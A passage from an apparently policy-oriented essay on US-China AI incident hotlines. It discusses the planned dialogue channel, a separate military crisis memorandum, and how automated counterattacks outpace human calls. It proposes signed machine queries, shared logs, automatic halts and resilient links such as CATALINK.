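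It is unclear whether the November meeting took place, and neither government seems to have reported by early December that it had. When a reporter asked about the date and attendees on 8 October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (in Chinese). The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026, in Chinese) still described the meeting as planned for that month.

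The governments also haven't published the rules for using the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted on the day of the announcement that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes found the same gaps in November, and also found no information about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The only hint about response times is in Bessent's speech of 10 November, covered in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, in which he described rapid warnings about serious incidents.

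As EconoTimes reports Bessent's remarks, each government would warn the other about incidents involving *its own* models. That suits an accident, when one side knows that its system has gone wrong. But if a spoofer forges an attack in China's name, Chinese officials have nothing to report, because no Chinese model has done anything. The American officials who detected the attack would have to ask about it first. The published statements neither provide for such questions nor rule them out.

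The two militaries are working on a separate arrangement. Xinhua's list of results includes a promise to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) quotes a Beijing analyst who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability between the countries last. Officers and officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The American account, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (Newsroom America, 2026), mentions additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, but no decisions. The Chinese account, *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (Xinhua, 2026), says the two sides discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation.

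Disagreements inside the US administration slowed progress on the memorandum, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised by Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (in Russian). The negotiators hoped for an agreement around the Shenzhen summit of 18 and 19 November, but neither side seems to have announced one. The existing rules for ships and aircraft, which resemble the 1972 agreement, stayed in use. The two militaries reviewed them in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

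Having two channels could cause confusion about which one to use. The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks that the Treasury led on the US side, while defence officials run the military talks. An autonomous drone acting unexpectedly in the South China Sea would be both an AI incident and a military one, and an officer with only a few minutes to act should not have to work out which office to call.

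### Minutes against milliseconds

Even a well-run hotline is far too slow to interrupt an exchange between two programs. The freight and payroll companies' programs answer each other four times a second. The table shows how many replies they could exchange while people did some of the actions described so far.

| What people did | Time it took | Replies in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Officers at NORAD ruled out a missile attack (1979) | 6 minutes | 1,440 |
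| India and Pakistan went from a call to a ceasefire (2025) | 85 minutes | 20,400 |
| US officials received and decoded Khrushchev's message (1962) | about 12 hours | about 170,000 |
| India acknowledged firing a missile into Pakistan (2022) | 2 days | about 700,000 |

Even the six-minute check would have come long after the programs had filled the companies' lines.

We can work out how slow an exchange must be for a call to help. If a disturbance grows by a factor $G$ on each round trip, each round trip takes a time $\tau$, and people need a time $T$ to arrange a halt, it will have grown by

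$$G^{T/\tau}$$

when they succeed. Take the pair with a loop gain of 1.21, which needs about 36 round trips to grow a thousandfold. If arranging a halt takes an hour, each round trip has to last at least 100 seconds for growth to stay below that. Ships manoeuvring around each other may be that slow. Computers attacking each other are not.

A call can still prevent further escalation. In Altmann and Sauer's drone scenario, the commanders may have an hour to decide whether to attack larger targets, and in that time each could learn that the other side had not ordered the first shot. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024), published by Lawfare, describes a similar scenario in which a US drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea and the US military wants to tell China that the drone's actions are unintended. In a second scenario, a third country's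 AI system is trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two governments "may have only minutes to work together".

### Agreeing on what counts as an incident

Part of the delay comes from people working out what is happening and whether to call. logogram argues in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the existing links between Washington and Beijing fall short on expertise and agreed procedures as well as on speed and resilience. One of the paper's examples is a compromised AI system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries. A duty officer unfamiliar with such an attack would probably have to find a specialist before answering. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that a government could misread a technical fault as an attack if there are no shared criteria for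 giving notice.

A Chinese commentary from October, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, set out what the November talks on AI between China and the US should settle. The two sides would first need to agree on what counts as a major risk. They would then decide which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what should happen if one side failed to report.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, reject the analyst Paul Triolo's proposal for a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as autonomous military escalation and the use of AI by third parties. They think the US and China don't yet trust each other enough for this and should begin more modestly, with regular exchanges between technical experts. They do allow that each side might commit to contacting the other when something urgent happens.

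Their objection is stronger against red lines than against a list of events to report. A red line is a government's promise not to do something, and its rival has to believe that promise. The 1971 agreement only required the two governments to send a message when one of a few named kinds of event occurred, and they signed it during the Cold War. A similar list for AI could include an unexplained attack that appears to come from the other country's systems. This would fill the gap in Bessent's description by requiring the side that detected the attack to ask about it.

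### Messages between machines

Programs can exchange alerts faster than people can if both sides agree on definitions. For example, a 2012 internet standard called Real-time Inter-network Defense defined messages that one network could send another to request help tracing an attack, including one with a forged sender address.

In the invented example, the payroll company's program could send the freight company's program a signed question before retaliating, with the time of the hostile kilobyte and a fingerprint of its contents. The freight company's program would search its record of outgoing traffic and reply, perhaps a twentieth of a second later, that it had sent no such message. The payroll company's program would then not retaliate, and the forgery would have led only to a blocked address.

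Messages could also help after an exchange had begun, if each program recorded which incoming attack it was answering. The freight company's log would show that its four-kilobyte attack answered a two-kilobyte attack from the payroll company. The payroll company's log would show that its two-kilobyte attack answered a one-kilobyte attack, which the freight company had no record of. The logs would still differ on who started the exchange, but they would match on every later step, so engineers at both companies would know which message to investigate.

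A program could falsely deny every attack. If the payroll company accepted every denial, the freight company could attack it daily at no risk. The payroll company might accept denials only for small, isolated attacks, much as a generous tit-for-tat player forgives only some defections. And if an intruder had taken over one of the freight company's machines, the attack would appear in the freight company's records, so its program would correctly confirm it.

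The alerts need protection against loops of their own. A badly written program might treat a reply as a new question and answer it, as the faulty internet servers do with error messages. Each question should therefore get one reply, and no reply should trigger another message. A spoofer with a stolen signing key could also order a halt just before breaking in, so a halt message, like a circuit breaker, should stop only the counterattacks.

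Governments would be more reluctant than companies to answer such questions. A precise query about an attack reveals what the sender's sensors can detect, and an honest answer could expose a secret operation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. A fingerprint of one hostile message might qualify, though the attacker would still learn from it that somebody had noticed.

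### Links that survive the attack

A crisis link is useless if the crisis disables it. In the invented example, hostile traffic fills each company's line within seconds, so engineers who make calls over the internet can't reach each other. It took much less to disable the original Washington-Moscow cable, which a Finnish farmer once cut with a plough. The two governments agreed in 1971 to add satellite links.

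The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has been developing CATALINK. Its website, which also hosts *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), describes CATALINK as a resilient global communications system for preventing the start or escalation of conflict. Leaders of several countries would get simple devices for sending text messages over a network that can switch to other routes when ordinary ones fail.

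A hotline connecting several countries would help against a third party because the two rivals could question a suspected instigator or ask a neutral government what its sensors had detected. But CATALINK is still a project and does not yet connect rival governments. It also would not have helped in 2001 or 2023, when the calls reached Beijing but nobody wanted to take them.

### Stopping before calling

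A call takes much longer than the exchange it concerns, so the programs generally have to halt first. Each program would automatically stop counterattacking at a preset limit, alert the other program, and summon a person. The call would then take place after the escalation had stopped.

A halt has to last as long as the other side takes to answer. A 15-minute pause, like the one used on the US stock market, would have ended more than an hour before the Indian and Pakistani ceasefire of 2025 began. In 2001, Chinese officials took almost 12 hours to respond. Programs that restart on such a timer would resume fighting while their owners were still waiting for an answer. It is safer for counterattacks to stay off until a person on each side turns them back on.

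Two governments can settle most of the details of a hotline call before any crisis. They can agree who will answer at any hour, what that person may say without asking a superior, and which records each side will show the other. They can also rehearse the call, as US exchanges rehearse their trading halts. During a real call, they would still have to decide which response rules to change before restarting their automated systems.
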